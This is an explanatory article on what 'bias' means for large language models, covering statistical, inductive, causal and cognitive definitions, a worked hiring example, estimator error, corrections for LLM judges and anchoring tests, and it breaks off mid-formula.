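# What "bias" means in large language models: statistical, psychological and causal definitions

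## What "bias" refers to, and what can be measured in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies also use them to sort documents, answer customers and screen job applications. Researchers have called the models biased in several senses: their estimates err in one direction, an irrelevant number in the question sways their answers, they link nurses with women and doctors with men, or they treat two equally qualified people differently. In each case, researchers compare the model's output with a standard it ought to match, such as a true value, a rule of reasoning or equal treatment. A model can meet one of these standards while failing another.

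Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the word "bias" to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve. They suggest that it took on a negative sense in statistics with Ronald Fisher, who used it for the difference between an estimate and the true value. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. Engineers still use the word neutrally. In electronics, as *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes, bias sets the zero point around which part of a circuit operates, and in a neural network a "bias" is one of the numbers that training adjusts.

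Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, illustrate the difficulty with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips the die into a game cheats the other players, but students who build the same die because their teacher promised better grades for more sixes cheat nobody. The die has the same physical tendency in both cases, so measuring the die alone cannot show whether its use is unfair.

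### Papers without a definition

Most papers on bias in AI systems do not define it. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed ten years of papers from four venues: the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the general AI conference AAAI, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. A keyword search found 727 papers. They screened the abstracts by hand, kept work on biases tied to human identity or to slanted content such as political opinion, and read the remaining 189 papers in full. In 155 of these, or 82%, they found no working definition of bias. Of those 155, 61 gave only examples, such as a translation system that turns a woman doctor into a man because most doctors in its training data are men. Another 94 gave only a metric or formula, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved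 images. The other 34 of the 189 papers explained in words what they meant by bias.

If the 94 papers that give only a formula count as defining bias, 61 of the 189 papers leave it undefined, about a third. A formula is often more exact than a sentence, but Ghosh and Wilson have reason not to accept one as a definition. The image formula gives zero when a search for "nurse" returns as many men as women, but it doesn't explain why equal numbers are right and the actual proportions in the profession are wrong. One of the 34 verbal definitions, by Guan and colleagues, says that bias favours one individual or group over others "in ways that deviate from accepted standards", though someone still has to specify those standards.

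The 82% describes four venues. The search could miss papers whose authors used other words in their titles and abstracts, and it left out journals and unpublished preprints. But the complaint is an old one. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, had surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, all from before May 2020, and found their motivations "often vague, inconsistent, and lacking in normative reasoning". They point to three quite different things that researchers had all called racial bias:

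- Word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents words, place names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.
- Programs that rate the emotion in a sentence give different scores when the name in the sentence changes.
- Filters for abusive language rate tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English.

The filter disadvantages the writer of a text, while the other two cases concern the people a text mentions. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. Blodgett and colleagues also compared the harms researchers worried about with what they measured. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation, in which a system distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly between groups, but only four of them included a technique for measuring or reducing it. The rest typically measured something else, often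 stereotypes, and assumed that unfair decisions would follow.

Their advice was to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that gave a definition and cited that advice. Definitions also remain as varied as before. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed a small, hand-picked set of 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias alone. Their definitions of bias included stereotyped associations, worse performance on non-Western data and lower scores for some groups of job seekers. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used a program to group the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles by shared vocabulary. They found that some researchers treat bias as a statistical setting to tune, with no suggestion that anything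 is wrong.

### What a model puts out

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token *t*:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

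A language model has a distribution over answers to a question, so the same application for the same job can get "invite" on one run and "reject" on the next. A user can set the software to pick the most likely token every time, which makes the answer repeatable but hides the rest of the distribution.

Two stages of training shape these probabilities. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a large text collection, and each error leads to small adjustments of its weights, the numbers that determine its output (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Then, in post-training, people write example answers for the model to imitate, or rank several of its answers. A second network learns to predict these rankings and scores the model's answers, and further training adjusts the model to raise that score. InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, learned from about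 40 mostly English-speaking raters. People preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of gender and social bias.

Researchers have since tried to find out which stage produces the stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used paired sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, and then roughly levelled off. The model also tended to favour the stereotyped sentence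 more strongly when the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text.

Post-training changed the models' biases little in these experiments, and not always in the same direction. The average preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports similar stability inside another open model, Olmo 3, across eight post-training checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues conclude that removing such biases requires intervening during pretraining.

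That conclusion may not carry over to the leading systems. None of the models tested had more than 13 billion parameters, and improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). There is also evidence that post-training can change a model's social judgments. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that Llama became more likely to put personal preference above cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became less likely to. Word associations may be harder to change than the position a model takes when asked for a judgment.

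### Probabilities, answers and decisions

What a researcher can measure depends on their access to the model. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, group the methods by whether they use embeddings, token probabilities or only generated text. Researchers can use all three with an open model, but a chat interface often provides only the text.

The choice of method affects the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probabilities that "he", "she" or "they" would follow. They also counted the pronouns in ten generated answers per prompt. Then they changed the wording, for example by mentioning gender or by phrasing the prompt as an instruction. Rewording the prompt changed the pronoun in roughly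 half of the test cases. Wordings that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, which suggests that some published scores describe how models respond to tests and are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The shifts also looked larger in the generated answers than in the probabilities, because a small change in probability can change which word is printed. For example, if the probability of "he" falls from 52% to 48% and that of "she" rises by the same amount, a program that always prints the likelier word will switch from "he" to "she" every time.

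A model can also have a tendency that doesn't appear in a sample of its text. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) warns that biased associations are often in unlikely continuations, which someone who reads only one answer is unlikely to see. A continuation with a probability of 1% will be absent from ten sampled answers about nine times in ten, but it should appear about 10,000 times in a million conversations.

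*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which probability-based bias scores did not correlate with discriminatory decisions. An employer who wants to know how a model treats applicants therefore learns little from its sentence probabilities and has to look at its decisions. Averaging over many kinds of stereotype can also hide large differences between models. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of one model that differed only in the random seed for training, the overall score on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19.

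### Four definitions and a hiring example

Even a complete record of decisions does not settle what "bias" means. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, imagine a study in which women do better than men at poker and the researchers report a "gender bias". The researchers might mean that they have misjudged how well men and women really play. They might mean that the players depart from optimal poker, or that some players treat others unfairly because of their gender. Traag and Waltman distinguish three established meanings of the word and add a proposal of their own:

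- Statistical bias is the average value of an estimator, a procedure that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity, minus the target value it should hit.
- A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a norm of rationality, such as a model of rational choice.
- An implicit bias is an association or preference that shows in indirect tests or in behaviour, whatever the person says openly, and that violates a norm such as the equal treatment of men and women.
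- A causal bias, their own proposal, is a direct effect of one variable on another that people judge unjustified, where "direct" means that the effect remains when everything that lies between the two variables stays fixed.

A hypothetical example helps to compare these definitions. A company uses a language model to decide which of 200 job applicants to interview. Of the 100 women, 40 have long experience in the trade and 60 have short experience. Of the 100 men, 60 have long experience and 40 have short experience.

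| Experience | Women | Women invited | Men | Men invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 28 (70%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Short | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 46 (46%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

The group gap, which is the raw difference in average outcome, is 18 percentage points in favour of men. The difference is 10 points both among applicants with long experience and among those with short experience. Experience makes a larger difference than gender, since the invitation rate for both women and men is 40 points higher with long experience than with short.

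The company's records do not show how well any of the 200 would have done the job, or why fewer of the women have long experience. They also do not show whether the model responded to an applicant's gender or to something else in the application that is correlated with gender.

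## Bias as the error of an estimator

To call the hiring model statistically biased, someone first has to say what its invitation rates should have been. In symbols, statistical bias is

bias = E[estimate] − target value

The E stands for "expected value", the average over many repetitions of the same procedure. A positive bias means that the procedure overestimates on average, and a negative bias means that it underestimates. Bias is a property of the procedure, so one wrong estimate doesn't prove that the procedure is biased.

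### Two tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, scores tails as 0 and heads as 1, and uses the scores to estimate the coin's variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The coin's mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the true variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The tosser doesn't know the true mean, so they use the mean of the two scores instead. They then do the natural thing, which is to square each score's distance from that mean, add the squares and divide by n, the number of tosses. The two tosses have four equally likely results.

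| Scores | Mean of the scores | Variance with divisor n | Variance with divisor n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With divisor n, the estimates average 0.125, so the bias is −0.125. The estimates are too low on average because the sample mean is at the center of the sample, so squared distances from it never add up to more than those from the true mean and usually add up to less. Dividing by n − 1, which is 1 here, removes the bias exactly.

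The unbiased version is not obviously better, though. It gives either 0 or 0.5 and so misses the true value by 0.25 every time, while the biased version is exactly right half the time. Statisticians often compare estimators by their mean squared error, which has two parts:

E[(estimate − target value)²] = bias² + variance of the estimate

This follows because each error is the sum of the distance from the estimate to the estimator's average and the distance from that average to the target. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a product. The product averages to zero because the estimates' distances above and below their average cancel. For the coin, divisor n gives 0.015625 + 0.015625 = 0.03125, and divisor n − 1 gives 0 + 0.0625 = 0.0625. The biased estimator has half the mean squared error of the unbiased one because dividing by the larger number also makes the estimates vary less from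 sample to sample.

A language model's preferences also vary with context. *Bias and Volatility* (2024), a study of 12 models, splits the risk of discrimination into a part that comes from persistent prejudice and a part that comes from this variation. If a model favours men by 10 points under one wording of a prompt and women by 10 points under another, its average bias over the two wordings is zero, but every applicant is still assessed with a 10-point bias.

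### Inductive bias

Machine-learning researchers also use "inductive bias" to mean the assumptions that let a learner go beyond its examples. Suppose a company's records cover applicants with four and eight years of experience, and a new applicant has six. One rule that fits the records rates her between those two groups. Another rejects everyone with exactly six years and fits the records equally well. Choosing the first rule requires a preference for smooth rules, which cannot come from the records. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, calls it widely recognised that learning depends on inductive bias, citing work that goes back to 1967. In a neural network, many of the assumptions come from the architecture and the training method.

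Such assumptions affect both parts of the mean squared error. Someone who assumes that every coin is fair will estimate the variance of a toss as 0.25 without tossing anything. This estimate never varies, and for a fair coin it has no statistical bias. For a two-headed coin, whose true variance is zero, it has a bias of +0.25. A learner with weaker assumptions follows the data more closely, so its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

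### What a language model estimates

The coin has only one true variance, but a language model's output can serve as an estimate of several quantities, so the size of its bias depends on which one a researcher picks.

Pretraining fits a model to human text. Resnik treats a language as a probability distribution over strings of words and a language model as an approximation of that distribution. The approximation is better the more closely the model's probabilities match those of real text. If people who mention a nurse go on to write "she" in 90 cases out of 100, a model that gives "she" a probability of 90% has no error by this standard, regardless of the actual share of women in nursing.

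Developers can train language models only on a sample of human text. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 200 papers, compares the resulting problem with selection bias in classical statistics, where the people in a study differ systematically from the population. Its example is that men might be over-represented in texts about leadership or science. Whether that is a sampling error depends on what the sample is meant to represent. If people really write more about male leaders, the sample matches human text but not the world.

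Researchers can also compare the output directly with facts about the world, such as the share of women in an occupation or the share of adults who hold some opinion in a survey. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for occupations, using ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. For each of 106 jobs, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story whose named main character had that job, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Depending on the model, the share of men was on average 14 to 29 percentage points below the US labour figures.

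They also ranked the jobs in each model's output from most male to most female, and compared this ranking with the labour figures and with a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour figures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.72 against the ratings and 0.62 against the labour figures, while GPT-4o scored 0.57 and 0.54. The models thus wrote too many women into most jobs but still kept roughly the stereotyped order, so the average deviation alone would describe them poorly.

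Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked for the stage of training at which the extra women appear. They compared the pretrained version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with checkpoints from the end of each of its three post-training stages. Each checkpoint wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the worker's gender, 9,600 stories in all, and a second model classified the character's gender. The stories had a higher share of women than 2025 US labour figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations. After the first post-training stage, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds, rising to 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half the pretrained model's characters in an occupation were women, multiplying the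 odds by 3.14 would raise that share to about 76%.

The example texts used in the first post-training stage do not explain the increase. They contain only 7.7% more female than male words, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. Some of the first jump may come from the prompts, since the pretrained model had to continue a story opening while the later checkpoints received an instruction, but the later rise from 2.31 to 3.14 happened under identical prompts. Post-training added to an existing excess. In nearly all of the 84 occupations on a longer list, the pretrained model already gave women a larger share than they have in the labour figures.

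Errors on race can be larger. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models generated fictional workers for 41 occupations. Compared with US labour figures, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

However, none of these researchers asked a model for a labour statistic. A novelist can write about a female plumber without being wrong about how many plumbers are women, and the same model might give the correct percentage if a user asked for it. The researchers chose the labour figures as the target. Even if a model's output matched those figures, the match would not show whether the model and the labour market produce them for the same reasons.

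Finally, the target can be the world as it ought to be. In *AMBEDKAR*, Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) take their standard from the articles of the Indian Constitution on equality and non-discrimination. They hid the names of religions and castes in news passages and asked models to rewrite each passage with the names filled in. Their bias score is the share of names that a model recovers correctly, because they reason that a high share means the model associates particular groups with particular topics. If a passage about a protest over job quotas originally mentioned Dalits, a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, filling in "Dalit" counts as 100% bias and "Muslim" as 0%.

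A model that recovers every name is a perfect estimator of human text, yet it gets the worst possible score on this measure of bias. The measure is also flawed on its own terms, because a model that wrongly writes "Muslim" into every passage about violence would score well, even though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues want to prevent exactly that sort of stereotype.

The targets can also conflict in political matters. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a model may look politically biased because it rejects a falsehood. A user who expects equal support for both sides will then see a slant where a fact-checker sees none. *From Bias to Positionality* argues that in general use, such as writing fiction, there is no standard to measure bias against. It proposes describing the position a model's output reflects and who gave the model that position, instead of measuring its distance from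 neutrality. That seems right for a short story, but a hiring model makes decisions, and people can usually name a target for a decision, even if they disagree about which one.

### The hiring example with two targets

In the hiring example, the model invited 64% of the men and 46% of the women. We treat these as averages over many runs, so we can ignore chance. Suppose first that the target is what the company's recruiters would have decided, and that the company trained the model to copy them, which it does exactly. The recruiters would then also have invited 64% of the men and 46% of the women, so the model's bias is zero for both groups. Any prejudice the recruiters had is part of the target, so it can't be detected by this calculation.

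Suppose the company asks a panel of experts instead. They would invite 75% of applicants with long experience and 30% of those with short experience, whether men or women. That is 45 of the 60 men with long experience and 12 of the 40 with short experience, or 57% of all the men. For women, it is 30 of the 40 with long experience and 18 of the 60 with short experience, or 48%.

| Group | Model | Experts | Bias of the model |
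|---|---|---|---|
| Men, long experience | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| Men, short experience | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| All men | 64% | 57% | +7 points |
| Women, long experience | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| Women, short experience | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| All women | 46% | 48% | −2 points |

Most of the error comes from inviting too many men. The figure for women does not show that the whole shortfall comes from women with long experience, while those with short experience are invited at exactly the rate the experts would choose. Across all 200 applicants, the bias is only +2.5 points because the errors for men and women partly cancel.

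The experts' decisions have a group gap of 9 points because more of the men have long experience. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have the same gap. A company that wanted equal invitation rates, which is one of the group fairness criteria, would have to choose a different target. If that target were 55% for each group, the model's bias would be +9 points for men and −9 for women. The experts' decisions are only a stand-in for what an employer cares about, which is how well each applicant would have done the job. Nobody knows that for the applicants the company turned away.

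### Resnik's argument

Resnik argues that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. In terms of estimation, he claims that a model that estimates human text with little error will be biased relative to the world as it ought to be. To predict text well, a model has to learn some of the structure in the minds of the people who wrote it, and that structure includes stereotypes along with grammar and everyday physics. He argues that the model cannot use the frequencies in the text to identify which parts are harmful.

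He illustrates this with three statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The other two are facts that could have been otherwise, but using them has different consequences. Nobody minds if a system uses blue clothing to guess who is a nurse. At a party, assuming that a guest in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a guest in a suit amounts to guessing by gender, which is unacceptable in many contexts even if the statistics support it. In a text collection, all three statements are patterns of words that occur together.

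Resnik doesn't expect post-training to fix this, and compares the attempt to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Developers choose the raters and write their instructions, so the biases of a few raters replace those of an enormous number of writers. Norms also change, sometimes within weeks. When developers train a model on human preferences, they normally add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because without it the model can drift into gibberish that still earns high scores. The penalty also preserves what the model learned in pretraining, including stereotypes.

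The occupation studies support part of this account. Post-training changed what the models wrote, raising the share of women, which was already above the labour figures, but the occupational stereotypes remained. Gadhia and colleagues cite Resnik's article among work suggesting that post-training changes how bias appears without removing the underlying associations.

The weakest step is the claim that text gives a model no basis for the distinction. People also write that one shouldn't assume a woman at a party is a nurse, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those sentences too. downes.ca's *Stochastic parrots extended* (2024), a short blog comment, also questions whether models are unable to separate meanings from statistical generalisations. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference, but replies that its other behaviour need not match the description. He cites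 work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found models that described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

When a reviewer pressed him on the point, Resnik (2024) admitted in the preprint that he had no proof. He asked critics for a counter-argument, or for evidence other than the model's own answers. He also acknowledged that his conclusion could change if developers trained on carefully selected text or gave models something other than text to learn from. His argument makes it very plausible that pretraining puts stereotypes into a model, but it does not establish that the model must act on them in every task.

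Readers of Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a blog discussion of the preprint in June 2024, objected to the nurse example. One of them, Philip Taylor, asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics justified it. Another answered that such assumptions help keep a sexist past alive. Resnik conceded that judging what is likely is subtler than judging what is true of a particular person. He gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan because people in the applicant's group default more often. He suggested that the bank considers only the group and ignores everything else it could know about the applicant.

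That reply applies only to a bank that ignores the rest of the application. A bank could use income, savings and repayment history, and add group membership because it still improved the prediction slightly. Many people would still call the decision unfair, even though the bank had considered the whole application. Answering Taylor's question therefore requires deciding which information a bank may use, which better statistics cannot determine.

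### Resnik's formulas

Resnik also proposes a way to measure bias. He starts with the general inclination of any system that turns an input *a* into an output *o*:

B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

P(o) is the distribution of outputs before the system receives the input, and P(o | a) is the distribution afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over the possible outputs, and it equals zero when P and Q are the same. If the input changes nothing, D is zero and B is infinite, which fits the everyday idea of a biased person as someone who made up their mind beforehand.

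Resnik stresses that this first measure is free of value judgments. It has to be, because in the hiring case a recruiter who invites every man and rejects every woman gets a low score for responding strongly to the application, while one who ignores the application and flips a coin gets an infinite score.

For harmful bias he changes the comparison:

Bₕ = 1 / D( P(o | full input) ‖ P(o | input without forbidden information) )

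The forbidden information is whatever the system ought not to use, such as the applicant's gender. Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which the output arises from unacceptable uses of information, but the formula does the opposite. For example, suppose a model would invite a man with long experience with a probability of 75% if it could not see his gender. The table shows what happens as gender makes more of a difference, using natural logarithms.

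| Probability with gender visible | Probability with gender hidden | D | Bₕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0 | infinite |
| 80% | 75% | 0.007 | 143 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.144 | 7 |

Under the second formula, a model that ignores gender completely gets an infinite harmful-bias score, and the score falls as the model relies on gender more. Taking the inverse makes sense in the first formula, where ignoring the input is the fault, but not in the second, where the model should ignore the forbidden information. The second formula is the same in the preprint and the published article in *Computational Linguistics*. Using D instead of its inverse would fix it, because a model that ignores gender would then score zero and the others would score higher.

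The mistake does not affect Resnik's main argument, which he says depends on no particular definition of harm. But even the repaired formula requires a decision about what to remove. Resnik gives the example of information "related to" protected categories. In the hiring example, experience is related to gender because women have less of it on average, so removing information about experience would also remove the best available sign of who can do the job.

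### Automatic judges as estimators

Researchers usually measure a model's bias by counting something, such as the answers that contain a stereotype. Because human raters are slow and expensive, they often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to do the counting. The share of answers the judge flags is an estimate of the true share, and this estimate has its own statistical bias.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of stereotyped answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 5% of the answers are in fact stereotyped. Among 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 stereotyped ones and 95 of the 950 clean ones. In total it flags 135 answers, or 13.5%, which is more than twice the true rate. About 70% of those flags are false alarms.

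In general, let θ be the true rate, s the share of stereotyped answers that the judge catches and f the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged answers p is then

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f = f + θ × (s − f)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and showed that an uncorrected judge overstates any true rate below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates any rate above it. This judge therefore exaggerates bias when fewer than one third of answers are stereotyped.

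The same judge makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cuts the true rate from 5% to 2%, the flagged share falls only from 13.5% to 11.4%, so a 60% reduction looks like a 16% one. A judge can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose 5% of answers about women and 5% of answers about men are stereotyped, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the clean answers about women and only 5% of those about men. It will flag 13.5% of the answers about women and 8.75% of those about men.

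To use the correction, researchers estimate s and f by having people label a sample of the same answers. When the true rate is low, small errors in these numbers can change the corrected estimate a lot. If researchers estimated a false-alarm rate of 12% when it was really 10%, the corrected estimate would drop from 5% to 2.2%. The variance of the corrected estimate also grows as s and f get closer, because the formula divides by their difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology which found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one. This happens when, as with the two tosses of the coin, removing the bias increases the variance by more than it reduces the squared bias.

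Reusing one set of labels for several models is even riskier. Fiedler had LLM judges mark the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to test questions with known answers. In biology, one judge's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison that used the same labels for both models, the corrected result ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies when judges mark answers as stereotyped or clean, so an auditor who compares two models for bias should have people label a sample of each model's answers.

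A judge's error rates also depend on the type of text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation make judges more likely to call a text biased, with the largest effect in the most sensitive categories. The proposed explanation is that a judge can find bias from one suspicious fragment but has to understand the whole text to clear it. Error rates estimated on tidy text would therefore undercorrect the results for social media posts. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the proportion of stereotyped answers differs between the labelled sample and the test. It fails when s and f change, as they do with noisy text.

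Judges have other systematic tendencies, such as a preference for longer answers or a pull towards a number in the prompt. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for such tendencies automatically. It rewrites the worse of two answers to make it more tempting, for example by adding something novel, and checks whether the judge now picks it more often. They used the program to build a test on which four of five strong models chose the better answer no more often than random guessing would. Because they designed the test to mislead judges, its error rates are weak evidence about routine marking. But a developer who trains a model to score well with a judge may unintentionally produce similarly tempting answers, and the error rates from an earlier labelled sample would then be too low.

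## Cognitive bias: departures from a standard of rational judgment

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a rule of reasoning. Suppose a manager plans to spend 40% of a budget on advertising, watches a roulette wheel stop at a high number and then decides on 60%. The wheel has no bearing on advertising, so at least one of the two decisions is faulty. Psychologists can often detect such errors without knowing the right answer, even in a budget decision, which has no true value from which to calculate a statistical bias.

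### Anchoring and framing

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. This usually works because nearer objects do look sharper, but on a hazy day it makes things seem farther away than they are. Tversky and Kahneman considered heuristics "quite useful" in general, and studied the errors to find out which heuristics people use.

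One of these errors is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in a group that saw the number 10 and 45% in a group that saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number in front of them and adjusting it too little. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product equal to 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw it written in ascending order.

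Framing changes a decision by changing only how the options are described. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group took the certain option, although the outcomes were the same.

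The standard for such cases comes from logic, probability theory or the theory of rational choice. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. Some participants learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, which tells how to update a probability on new evidence, gives

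odds(engineer | sketch) = [P(sketch | engineer) / P(sketch | lawyer)] × odds(engineer)

The term in square brackets is the same for both groups of participants because they read the same sketch. Their answers should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.44, whatever the sketch says. In fact they were nearly identical.

For decisions, the usual norm is expected utility theory. It assigns each option the value

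EU = Σ p × u(outcome)

where p is the probability of an outcome and u is its utility, a number for how much the person values it. The formula has no place for the wording of an option, so anyone who follows it must make the same choice in both versions of the disease problem.

### Which norm?

Other verdicts depend on the choice of norm. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100, and refuses. The gamble is worth $25 on average, so refusing is a mistake if people should maximise their average winnings. Expected utility theory allows people to value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, a person should refuse the gamble only if they have less than $300, so a refusal by someone with $10,000 is still a mistake.

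Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) instead values gains and losses relative to a reference point and gives losses more weight. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, and refusing it is correct at any level of wealth. Kahneman and Tversky meant the theory to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. But anyone who thinks people really do mind losses that much has no reason to call the refusal a bias.

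The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a broader objection. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people handle base rates much better when they see counts instead of probabilities. Numbers used in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) illustrate this. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, few people see at once how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. In counts, 100 of 10,000 people are ill and 90 of them test positive, along with 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, or about 8%. On this view, part of the original error came from the format of the question.

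In 2009 Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton also argued that a heuristic that ignores some of the information can predict better than a more complex rule when data are scarce, because its estimates vary less. The biased coin-toss estimator has the same advantage. This is a good reason not to treat every shortcut as a fault. It is a weaker defence of letting a wheel of fortune influence an answer, although using numbers that other people mention is usually sensible.

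### Paired prompts for language models

Researchers test a language model for cognitive bias with two prompts that are identical except that the treatment prompt includes a feature that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number, and the control prompt does not. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such pairs covering 30 biases and 200 business decisions. In one control prompt, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service, with 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

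Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scored pairs from this benchmark with

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

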